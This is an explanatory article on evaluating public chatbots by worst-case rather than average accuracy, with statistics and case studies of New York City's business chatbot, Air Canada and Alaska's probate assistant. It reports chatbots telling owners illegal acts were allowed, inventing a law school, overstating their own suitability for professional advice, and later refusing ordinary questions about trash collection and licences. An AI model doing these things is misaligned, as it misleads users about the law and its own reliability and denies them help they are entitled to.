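# Testing public chatbots on their worst cases rather than their average

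## What averages hide in a public chatbot's test results

A public chatbot is a program that answers anyone's questions in everyday language, under the name of the institution that runs it. Governments, courts and companies use these chatbots alongside or instead of a help desk. Older chatbots matched each question to a reply that staff had approved in advance. Current ones use a large language model to compose a new reply to each question, so the first person to read an answer is usually the person who asked. Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the US research organisation MITRE, note that organisations deploying these systems find the output hard to predict, and that some of it is inaccurate or dangerous.

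Most public chatbots try to limit the problem through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and the language model answers from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government's chatbot does this. Before any question comes in, engineers filter the government's published guidance and cut the pages into short sections. When a user writes, a router classifies the message (a greeting, a request for advice, a real question) and a guardrail blocks inappropriate ones. A search component picks the sections closest in meaning to the question, and the language model is instructed to write an answer using only those sections. Another guardrail checks the answer.

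The search may still miss the page that matters, or the model may misstate what a retrieved page says. Stanley and Lettie add that the chance of finding every relevant document falls as the collection grows. So there is little reason to expect the same accuracy on every subject.

Testers ask the chatbot a set of questions, mark the answers and report the share that were correct. Experts mark well but slowly. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, is fast enough to run after every change. The Government Digital Service uses both experts and model judges. A model judge makes mistakes, and its rate of agreement with experts is also an average, so a judge that matches them on 95% of answers may do far worse on the few subjects with intricate rules.

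### The query surface and its slices

The query surface of a chatbot is everything it may receive, including every question in every wording and conversational context, even those its makers never intended. Nobody can list all of these inputs. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows about 10³⁷ ten-word strings, and although nearly all of them are nonsense, there are still too many sensible ones to test.

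The US government launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a guide to federal services, and reporters asked it who had won the 2020 presidential election. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot first replied that official sources did not show fraud changing the outcome, and later the same day said it could not answer political questions. The next morning, according to Lotz (2026) in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, it refused to answer Lotz and an editor in New Jersey but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden won. In Florida, two wordings of the question got different responses. By that afternoon Lotz was getting answers again. The experts Lotz consulted suggested hidden instructions, two underlying models that may treat a question differently, stored replies, or chance on a borderline subject. They could not choose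 between these explanations without knowing the chatbot's configuration. A single question can therefore amount to many test cases.

Testers cannot try every possible query, so they divide the query surface into slices. A slice is a defined part of the surface, such as questions on capital gains tax; statisticians call it a stratum. Testers can slice by subject, by wording, by the kind of person asking or by what happens if the answer is wrong. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a paper on finding performance differences between language models, gives the usual reason for slicing, which is that overall figures can hide stark differences between subgroups. It also explains that categories fixed in advance work only if somebody thought of the right ones and the data are labelled accordingly.

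Each slice has a traffic share, the fraction of real questions that falls in it. Operators learn these shares mainly by watching people use the service. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after its quiet release, with the strongest demand for tax, driving and transport, and benefits. Even among that many questions, only about 15 would come from a slice with a traffic share of 0.1%.

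### How a small slice disappears

Average accuracy is the sum, over all slices, of traffic share times accuracy:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here wᵢ is slice i's share of traffic, aᵢ is the accuracy on that slice, and the shares add up to 1. Worst-slice accuracy is the smallest aᵢ. Both measures come from research on machine-learning classifiers. *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (2024) uses both, with shares taken from the training data, and warns that large groups dominate the weighted average. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) writes the worst-group measure as the same minimum.

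Take a hypothetical chatbot with three slices, and a new version that its makers are thinking of releasing.

| Slice | Traffic share | Accuracy, old | Accuracy, new | Wrong answers per 100,000 questions, old | Wrong answers per 100,000 questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 95% | 97% | 4,000 | 2,400 |
| Harder | 18% | 75% | 75% | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Sensitive | 2% | 30% | 10% | 1,400 | 1,800 |
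| All | 100% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 9,900 | 8,700 |

The average score rises by 1.2 points while accuracy on sensitive questions falls by two thirds. A one-point gain on routine questions outweighs any loss of less than 40 points on sensitive ones, because routine questions make up 80% of the average and sensitive ones only 2%. Even if the new version had got every sensitive question wrong, its average would still have risen, to 91.1%.

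A chatbot that is right 90% of the time could still be wrong every time on one group of questions, if that group makes up a tenth of its traffic. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics. That average could hide the same failure if each test question counts equally and the group supplies a tenth of them.

The average depends on how the slices are weighted, and the mix of questions in a test set may differ greatly from the mix in real traffic. If testers drew equal numbers of questions from the three slices above, the old version would score 66.7% and the new one 60.7%, reversing the ranking.

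Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, used such a balanced set. They put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots, 50 each at low, moderate and high risk, and state that the mix does not represent what patients really ask. Respiratory physicians marked the answers. The weakest system, Grok 4.1, recommended too little urgency in 13.3% of all answers and in 22% of the high-risk ones. In counts, that is 20 errors in 150 and 11 in 50, which leaves 9 in the other 100. If high-risk questions made up 2% of traffic, the same performance would give an average of about 9.3%, and the high-risk slice would contribute less than half a point of it. (Fifty questions are not many: the 22% has a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 35%.)

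A model can do well on average without doing badly on some groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes networks that are highly accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups, for instance because they learn shortcuts that hold for most of the data. Training to improve results on the worst group, with stronger safeguards against overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. These networks were classifiers and the groups were known, which is a much simpler setting than open-ended chat.

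### Three meanings of "worst case"

People who ask for a chatbot's worst case may want the worst answer it could give to any possible input. A finite test can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst answer found, since untested inputs always remain. Guardrails do not remove this uncertainty, and the Government Digital Service concedes that no application of a language model is "completely foolproof". The score for a single input may also vary from one attempt to the next. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, some days apart, and the two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with the most consistent system and 84.7% with the least consistent, although the companies may have changed the systems in between.

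Finding the worst named slice is a more modest goal, and one testers can reach. They list the slices, put enough questions to each and report the lowest accuracy. The lowest of many noisy figures tends to come out too low. If a chatbot is truly 90% accurate in each of twenty slices and testers ask twenty questions per slice, there is a 59% chance that at least one slice will score 75% or less. A poor result on a small sample is therefore a reason to ask more questions in that slice before acting on it.

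Accuracy on a subset of cases is also an average. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service on clinician-written cases, each in 16 variants. On clear-cut emergencies, it chose the right level of urgency 48.4% of the time. But those emergencies covered only two medical scenarios, each in two versions. The service underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic emergency in 5 of 32. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, it underrated none of the 128 responses. The service had trouble with conditions whose danger shows in how they develop, so "emergencies" was too broad a category to show where it failed.

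The tail mean does without named slices. It is the average score of the worst fixed fraction of answers. Put n scores in order from lowest to highest, s₁ to sₙ, choose a fraction α, and let m be α times n, rounded to a whole number:

T = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

With 1,000 answers and α at 10%, the tail mean T is the average of the lowest 100 scores. In finance, this measure is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies it to repeated runs of a system, such as a language-model workflow that is usually right but occasionally makes a severe numerical error. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harm, applies it to the worst 5% of a model's prompts, averaging the highest scores because higher scores mean more harm. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) places the ordinary mean and the tail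 mean in one family of measures, where the ordinary mean weights all outcomes equally and the tail mean spreads its weight evenly over only the worst ones. The tail mean equals the ordinary mean at α = 100% and the single worst score at α = 1/n, where n is the number of answers in the test.

The tail mean works only when answers are marked on a scale. If they are marked right or wrong, it depends only on the average. In the example above, the worst 10% of the old version's answers are almost all wrong and score 1%, while the new version's worst 10% score 13% because it makes fewer errors in total. The new version therefore gets the better tail mean, even though it does much worse on the sensitive slice.

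With a severity scale, testers can measure how bad the worst answers are. Xiao and colleagues graded safety from 3 (clinically safe) down to 0 (clear potential for serious harm). Suppose 90 of 100 answers score 3, six score 2, three score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 2.85, but the mean of the worst ten is 1.5. Even the mean of the worst answers covers only the questions in the test, so if testers leave out sensitive questions, it can't reflect how the chatbot would answer them.

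### Rare answers and costly answers

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes differ greatly in their consequences. In the test of ChatGPT Health, accuracy was lowest on cases that needed no doctor, at 35.2%. In those errors, the service sent people with minor complaints to appointments they did not need, but never to an emergency department. When it got emergencies wrong, it told people with a dangerous condition to see a doctor within a day or two. Developers who looked only at which category had the lowest accuracy would fix the errors on minor complaints first.

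Severity weighting gives each kind of failure a cost. If cᵢ is the cost of a wrong answer in slice i, the expected loss per question is

L = w₁(1 − a₁)c₁ + w₂(1 − a₂)c₂ + … + wₖ(1 − aₖ)cₖ

In the worked example, the new version makes 1,600 fewer routine errors per 100,000 questions and 400 more sensitive ones. If routine and harder errors each count as 1 unit of harm, the release does net harm once a sensitive error counts as more than 4. If a sensitive error counts as 100, total harm rises by about a quarter. People will judge these values differently, but here they need to agree only on whether a sensitive error counts as more or less than 4. That should be easy when comparing a question about unlawful eviction with one about office hours.

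The number of failures also depends on how many questions a chatbot answers. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a million questions would produce about ten failures, and a billion questions a day would produce about 10,000 daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that even rare worst-case behaviour will occur at billions of queries a day. A random test of 1,000 questions would miss a failure this rare 99 times in 100. A clean result still gives a zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible, at a chosen confidence level, with a random test that found no failures.

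Whether ten failures in a million are tolerable depends on how much harm those ten do. An institutionally damaging failure is an answer that harms the organisation behind the chatbot far out of proportion to how often such answers occur. Air Canada had to pay a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds. Stanley and Lettie report that the airline argued the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said customers could not be expected to know which parts of the site were more accurate. The two researchers collected 52 incidents in which a conversational system's output did harm or could have, and found that the organisations involved lost some credibility in most or all of them. In one, Google overlooked a false statement by its chatbot Bard in an advertisement, and its shares fell 8%. The incidents came from a database of news reports, so they are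 good evidence of what can happen and how damaging it can be, but not of how often it happens.

Worst cases are defined by the damage they do, so a worst-case answer can be true. America.gov's first replies about the 2020 election were correct, but they drew attention because they contradicted the president who had launched the site. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that opposition politicians quickly circulated them. The next day the chatbot declined to answer the same question, though it still corrected one of Trump's claims about inflation. It was unclear whether officials had changed its settings. Testers should therefore record separately whether an answer is true and how much it damages the institution. If they combine the two, a true but embarrassing answer counts as a defect, and abstention (declining to answer, or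 saying that the answer is not known) counts as a fix.

### Where the average belongs

The average is the right number for several decisions. An operator judging how much good the service does needs the total number of correct answers, and in the worked example the new version gives 12,000 more per million questions. Most users ask ordinary questions, and the average describes the service they get. It is also the most stable basis for comparing versions, because it uses every question in the test.

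Operators who judge a system only by its worst slice could hold back a large improvement for everyone because of a handful of questions where errors do little harm. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call for both meaningful averages and more detailed measures. They checked 1,304 papers on tests for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, against criteria from research on public administration. No test met all the criteria. One criterion is a mix of tasks that matches real work, which is what makes an average meaningful. They also argue that a single top-level score is not enough to decide on deployment, and ask for measures of cost and of fairness between groups.

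A random sample large enough to measure a chatbot's average accuracy is nearly useless for measuring its accuracy on a small slice of traffic. If the average is near 90%, a random sample of 1,000 questions measures it to within about two percentage points. But only around 20 of those questions will come from a slice with 2% of the traffic, and if accuracy there is 30%, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. Narrowing that margin to five points takes about 320 questions from the slice. Testers would need to sample about 16,000 questions at random to collect that many, but they can write or select the 320 directly if they identify the slice beforehand.

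## New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to explain city rules to people who run small businesses. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (16 October 2023) promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on how to avoid violations and fines. It also said the city would develop a framework for judging the risks of AI tools, so the chatbot went live before the framework existed.

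The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services, and the city called it a pilot. Its web page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information" and included a small note that it might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content.

On 29 March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that covers technology, published an investigation of the chatbot with two local newsrooms, THE CITY and Documented. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), a repost of that investigation, describes how reporters asked questions that a landlord, employer or restaurant owner might ask and compared the answers with the law. They tried more than one wording on housing vouchers and found similar errors in other languages. Rosalind Black, who directs housing work at the legal aid group Legal Services NYC, then ran her own test and found more false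 answers.

The chatbot did not always give the same answer to the same question. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. After publication, a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers may withhold rent if the landlord doesn't make repairs, and the chatbot simply said no. Reporters entered the lawyer's exact words twice and got two very different responses, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*.

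### The answers and the law

| What the person asking wanted to do | The chatbot's answer | The rule in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a restaurant without accepting cash | Allowed | Illegal, with narrow exceptions |
| Turn away tenants with housing vouchers | Allowed | Illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Take workers' tips | Allowed | Illegal, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
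| Change staff schedules without notice | No rule on informing staff | Rules on informing staff exist |
| Lock out a tenant | Allowed | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Conceal the prices of funeral services | Allowed | Illegal under a federal rule |

The chatbot told reporters that no regulation in the city required businesses to accept cash. Local Law 34 of 2020, which the legislation site intro.nyc reproduces, makes it unlawful for a food store or retail establishment to refuse cash. The exceptions are notes above $20 and orders by telephone, post or internet, unless the customer pays on the premises. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, and each later one up to $1,500. The city had already enforced the law publicly. A year before the chatbot's launch, the ice cream chain Van Leeuwen paid $33,000 in penalties for going cashless, as ATM Marketplace's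 *Van Leeuwan backs off on cashless following NYC cash law* (2022) reports, and the mayor commented on the case in a press release.

The NYC Commission on Human Rights' *Lawful Source of Income* explains that the city's Human Rights Law protects tenants who pay with public assistance, including Section 8, the federal rent subsidy the reporters asked about. The chatbot's answer was plainly wrong in 2024, but a tester writing the question today would need to take more care. In March 2026 a state appeals court struck down New York State's own ban on rejecting tenants for their source of income, in a case about Section 8, and the state's attorney general appealed, according to Phillips Nizer's *New York Appellate Court Invalidates Section 8 Source-of-Income Requirement* (2026). In August, the Legal Aid Society (2026) was urging the state's highest court to reverse the ruling. The property lawyer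 Vetri, in *New York Appellate Ruling Reshapes Section 8 Housing Obligations*, thinks the city may have to reconsider its rule too.

The expected answer on whether stores must accept cash now has more legal support, because a statewide law with similar terms has taken effect, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York Law Requiring Retailers to Accept Cash Goes Into Effect* explains. Each expected answer in a legal test set therefore needs a date and a citation, and someone has to recheck it when the law changes.

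### A slice made of prohibitions

In all six questions in the table, someone wants to do something that a rule forbids, and the chatbot answers that it is allowed. Most of the rules are local exceptions to what a business owner elsewhere might take for granted. General writing about running a shop or renting out a flat tends to treat forms of payment and the choice of tenants as the owner's decision. A language model trained on such text can easily give a fluent but wrong answer if its search doesn't find the local rule.

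Retrieval makes this mistake hard to notice, because the model receives the same material whether the search missed a page or the rule does not exist. A handful of retrieved passages cannot establish that the city has no regulation on cash, since that would require knowing all the city's regulations. The city published little about how the chatbot worked, so this explanation is a guess from its answers. It also does not fit every case. The ban on hiding funeral prices is national, the rent question was about something a tenant might be entitled to do, and the minimum wage, which the chatbot also got wrong, is a plain question of fact. A slice of test questions about prohibitions would have caught many of the failures, but not the ones on rent and the minimum wage.

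A tester could have written this slice before launch from documents the city already had. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Inspection Checklist* for general retail shows shop owners what inspectors look for. The April 2026 edition has 21 requirements, each with its legal citation, and number 20 is the duty to accept cash. The department issued an earlier edition in January 2023, nine months before the chatbot's announcement.

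To turn a requirement into a test question, the tester imagines an owner who wants to do the opposite. Businesses may not set service prices by gender, so the question becomes "Can my salon charge women more for a haircut?" Shops may not sell over-the-counter medicine past its expiry date, so the owner asks about selling half-price cold tablets that expired last month. The marker can use the citation to check the answer.

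The slice should also include the exceptions. A shop may refuse a $50 note, or cash for a telephone order. Without questions like these, a chatbot that said no to everything would get full marks. Each question needs several wordings and attempts, because the chatbot sometimes answered the voucher question correctly. With one question per requirement, four wordings and five attempts each, the retail checklist yields 420 answers, few enough for people who know the rules to mark by hand.

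Testing every rule this way would be a much larger job. Small businesses face over 6,000 rules and regulations, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Signs Executive Order to Inventory and Cut Fines and Fees* (2026). But the city had already begun to rank them. A statement on the New York State Senate website describes a January 2022 order requiring agencies to identify the 25 violations behind the most summonses and fines for small businesses. By spring 2022, six agencies had reviewed 232 regulations that accounted for more than 280,000 violations in 2019, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Review of the Small Business Forward Initiative and Its Impact on Violations Enforcement*.

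The exercise's proposed reforms were a poor guide to what inspectors enforced, so testers would have needed the violation counts themselves. Of the 116 regulations the agencies proposed to change, 59 had produced no violations in 2021, although 26 of those 59 belonged to the sanitation department, which had paused enforcement during the pandemic.

The schedule of fines also provides a first estimate of the costs needed to weight wrong answers by severity. The comptroller's review lists fines of $250 for failing to protect a water meter and $6,000 for doing building work without a permit. But a fine measures what a wrong answer costs the owner, and reflects little of the harm to a worker who loses tips or a tenant who is locked out.

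The retail checklist does not cover tenants, so the tester would need other documents for questions about them. One is New York City's question-and-answer sheet for landlords, which covers whether a landlord may reject a voucher holder over a poor credit history. The landlord may not do so if the voucher covers the whole rent, but may make a credit inquiry if the tenant pays part of it. A chatbot that had only learned to say "you must accept vouchers" would have trouble with that question.

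### What the reporters' test established

The reporters wanted to know whether the chatbot gave unlawful advice, and a single example was enough to show that it did. They also showed that such advice was easy to get. Ten people asked the voucher question without needing a trick or an unusual phrase, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been right half the time on that question, this would happen only about once in a thousand such trials.

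The Markup chose its questions by hand instead of drawing them at random from real use, so it could not tell what share of all the chatbot's answers was wrong. It also could not tell how much harm the answers had done, because it was hard to know whether anyone had acted on them. The head of a restaurant association did say that a business owner had alerted him to inaccuracies.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) examines the wider project that included the chatbot. The technology office told the auditors that the chatbot was consistently over 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people had asked. Dividing by the number of questions gave accuracy rates ranging from 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025.

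Both figures were averages across all subjects, so a wrong answer about rubbish collection counted the same as one about wages. People asked a little over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025. Even at 95% accuracy, the chatbot would have answered about 110 of them wrongly.

User ratings were no better as a measure. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures seem to come from the same 50 negative ratings. Only 70 people rated an answer in those two months, and the 50 who disliked it were 71% of those raters and a little over 2% of 2,200 responses.

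User ratings are especially weak evidence of accuracy for questions about prohibitions. If the chatbot wrongly tells an owner who hopes to go cashless that it is allowed, the answer looks helpful and the owner has no reason to complain until an inspector arrives.

### Real use and disclaimers as a defence

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online. He conceded that it was wrong in some areas but argued that new technology has to go into "the real environment to iron out the kinks", as Lincoln Daily News' *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break* reports. His chief adviser compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service whose directions improved over time. The city's technology office said the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers.

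This argument is partly right, since users ask things that no tester would think of, and thousands of good answers are worth having. But most people who ask whether something is legal can't tell when the answer is wrong, unlike drivers sent to the wrong street by a map, who soon find out. Real use would expose these errors only if experts read the conversations, and experts could have asked the same questions before launch. Repairs were also slow. Six days after reporters published their investigation, the chatbot was still telling shop owners that they could refuse cash, an error the investigation had identified.

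Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" and objected to releasing unproven software without oversight, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. Black said the city should take the chatbot down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately.

The city changed the warnings first. Within days it had labeled the chatbot "a beta product" on the page, told visitors to double-check everything through the links provided, and warned them not to treat the responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. Reporters had also found that many answers came without links, which made the instruction to check them hard to follow. And the city had advertised the chatbot as a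 way to learn about compliance, so it was now warning people not to rely on the chatbot for one of its main purposes.

Later the city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. By 2025 the auditors were seeing a different failure, with the chatbot declining to answer ordinary questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. The technology office analysed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had left 23 unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. Its replies also still depended on wording. It gave a useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not to one about camps for a "kid 5 year old".

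The auditors recommended red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The office said it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023 as evidence. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

### How one wrong answer became a liability

At a panel discussion that March, the city's commissioner for small business services had brought up the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he said. He was referring to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling issued a few weeks earlier by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia.

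Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt did not get the refund.

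The airline case also involved a prohibition. According to the airline's own page, passengers could not claim the fare afterwards, and a tester working through the page's exclusions would have asked the chatbot whether they could.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

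The ruling has limited legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court judgment, and advises companies to warn customers of their chatbots' limitations.

The Air Canada case does not settle whether a warning like New York's would protect a chatbot's operator. Air Canada referred to terms in its contract but never produced them, so the tribunal had no disclaimer to assess. A prominent warning might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on an answer. But New York's warning told users to double-check the answers, and the tribunal did not expect Air Canada's customers to do that.

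It is also uncertain whether the airline ruling would apply to a city. The tribunal based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and people who consult a free public service have no such relationship with the city. In New York, the user could easily have borne the loss. The city's retail checklist states that businesses are responsible for knowing the rules, so the city could have fined an owner who refused cash on its own chatbot's advice.

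### The end of the service

The city withdrew the chatbot after a change of mayor. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that early in 2026 Zohran Mamdani, facing a $12 billion budget gap, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. He admitted that the saving would not close the gap. A member of his transition team who had seen the newsrooms' reporting suggested the cut. By 4 February, 22 months after the investigation, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted on its page that the beta test had ended.

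That July the city announced that every small business seeking to open would get a human client manager. The manager's duties include telling owners before an inspection what the inspectors will check (NYC Mayor's Office, *Open for Small Business*, 2026).

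## The Alaska courts' probate assistant

The Alaska Court System tested its chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), for more than a year before release, whereas New York put its chatbot online first and repaired it afterwards. AVA answers only questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property.

Alaska has 38 court locations, most of them off the road system (Alaska Court System, *2026 State of the Judiciary*, 2026). People who handle a family law case without a lawyer can get free guidance from court staff at a self-help centre, which had 5,691 contacts in 2024 (Klein, *Alaska Court System Overview*, 2025). Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, wanted a low-cost chatbot that would give people similar help with probate, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026). The National Center for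 State Courts, a non-profit, contributed a grant and advice. Tom Martin, a lawyer whose company LawDroid makes legal AI tools, built the system.

AVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, with material that the court's legal team prepared by hand. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, the team took frequently asked questions from legal documents and turned them into question-and-answer pairs. AVA can also ask for details before it answers. If someone types "Do I need to go to court?", it asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents.

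### From three months to more than fifteen

The team expected the project to take three months. In February 2025, *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) described AVA as in its final testing phase, but it was not released until eleven months later. By then the work had taken well over a year and three months, which Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts, attributed to the diligence needed to get it right.

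Much of the trouble came from AVA inventing information. When testers asked where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, though Alaska has no law school. The team had restricted AVA to its own knowledge base, but Souza told NBC News that it made things up whichever model they used.

An Alaskan might well notice a non-existent law school, but the testers also found AVA inferring incorrect legal principles, which a bereaved relative would have little chance of spotting. Runyon adds that answers were inconsistent. Trials with users showed that AVA kept offering condolences to people who had heard enough of them, a problem that a lawyer marking for accuracy could easily have missed. The team removed most of the condolences.

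The Alaska Court System released AVA in January 2026 and offers it to the public on its self-help page, *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*. Users must first read and accept some conditions. In the accompanying FAQ, the court warns that AVA may make mistakes and tells people to check each answer against the court pages linked beneath it. The court keeps transcripts of the conversations and says it may have outside organisations audit the answers and publish a report.

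### Ninety-one questions, then sixteen

According to the website of Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast on court management, the team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate. They put each question to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted AVA to bring its answers closer to the approved content, and the team tested it again.

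The podcast's website also links to the questions. The long version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) is numbered to 89, with two questions repeated. Many are basic, such as how long a case takes or what to do if nobody can find the will. Others are specific to Alaska, including six on fishing permits and boats and several on shares in Native corporations. A few fall outside probate. Testers asked AVA whether it could represent them in court and typed "My husband hits me" to see whether it would recognise that it should not simply keep discussing estates.

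Running and marking all 91 questions took too long. Jeannie Sato, who directs the courts' access to justice services, told NBC News that the team settled on 16, a mix of questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic ones that people would probably ask often. Court Leader's Advantage gives the number as 15, but the short version of *AVA Test Questions* (2026) has 16.

That short list does not show which question met which criterion. Presumably "What are the steps in a probate case?" is there because it is common, and the question from someone who thinks a brother forced their mother to sign her will is there because it is complicated. Only five of the sixteen questions repeat one from the long list word for word, and most of the others reword one. The questions on how to close a case and whether a guardian is paid have no counterpart in the long list.

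The cut removed some sensitive subjects. The short list has no question about violence at home, none about fishing permits, and none asking AVA to act as a lawyer. Nor does either published list include the question about where to get legal help, although that is the one known to have produced the imaginary law school. (It could be one of the two missing from the long list.)

### The cost of marking by hand

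The main constraint was people's time, and computing costs had little to do with the decision. Under one configuration, 20 queries cost about 11 cents, so all 91 would have cost about 50 cents. In a second article under the same title, Runyon lists the court's team as the administrator, the chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and says a first project of this kind often takes about 30% of each member's time.

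Legal answers are slow to mark because many questions have no single correct answer. One example from the short list is "What type of probate case do I need?" According to the Alaska Court System's *Getting Started*, the answer depends on the amount of money, the kind of property and who is claiming it. Some people can use an affidavit and need no court case. A marker therefore has to judge whether AVA asked for the right facts and whether it drew the right conclusion from them, which may mean testing it with the details of several invented families.

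If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each answer, one round of 91 questions takes about 15 hours, and one round of 16 takes less than three. The team was comparing two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doubles the work. Every change to the instructions or the knowledge base requires another round.

### What a perfect score would prove

The published lists don't include scores, so AVA's results on them are unknown. But we can work out how much the best possible result would show.

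Suppose AVA fails on a fraction p of all the questions people ask, and testers draw n of those questions at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of getting a good answer, so the probability that all n do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only one time in twenty:

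(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the equation reduces to np ≈ 3.

| Random questions, all answered well | Zero-failure bound (95%) | Shortcut, 3/n | Marking time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20.0% | 2.5 hours |
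| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% | 2.7 hours |
| 91 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 15 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 499 hours |

If a chatbot answers all 16 questions without failing, that is good evidence that it doesn't fail on a quarter of all questions, since a chatbot that did would pass the test only about once in a hundred tries. It could still fail on a sixth of all questions. Cutting the test from 91 questions to 16 saved about 12 hours a round on these assumptions, but raised the failure rate that could go undetected despite a perfect score from 3.2% to 17.1%.

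The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of AVA's real failure rate, which could be far lower or even zero. It holds only for a perfect score, and a single bad answer among the sixteen would raise it to about 26%.

The short list proves almost nothing about any one subject. It has one question about shares in a Native corporation, and with n = 1 the formula gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. Testers who want bounds on many subjects at once, or on very small failure rates, need far more questions.

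### Why even these bounds are too generous

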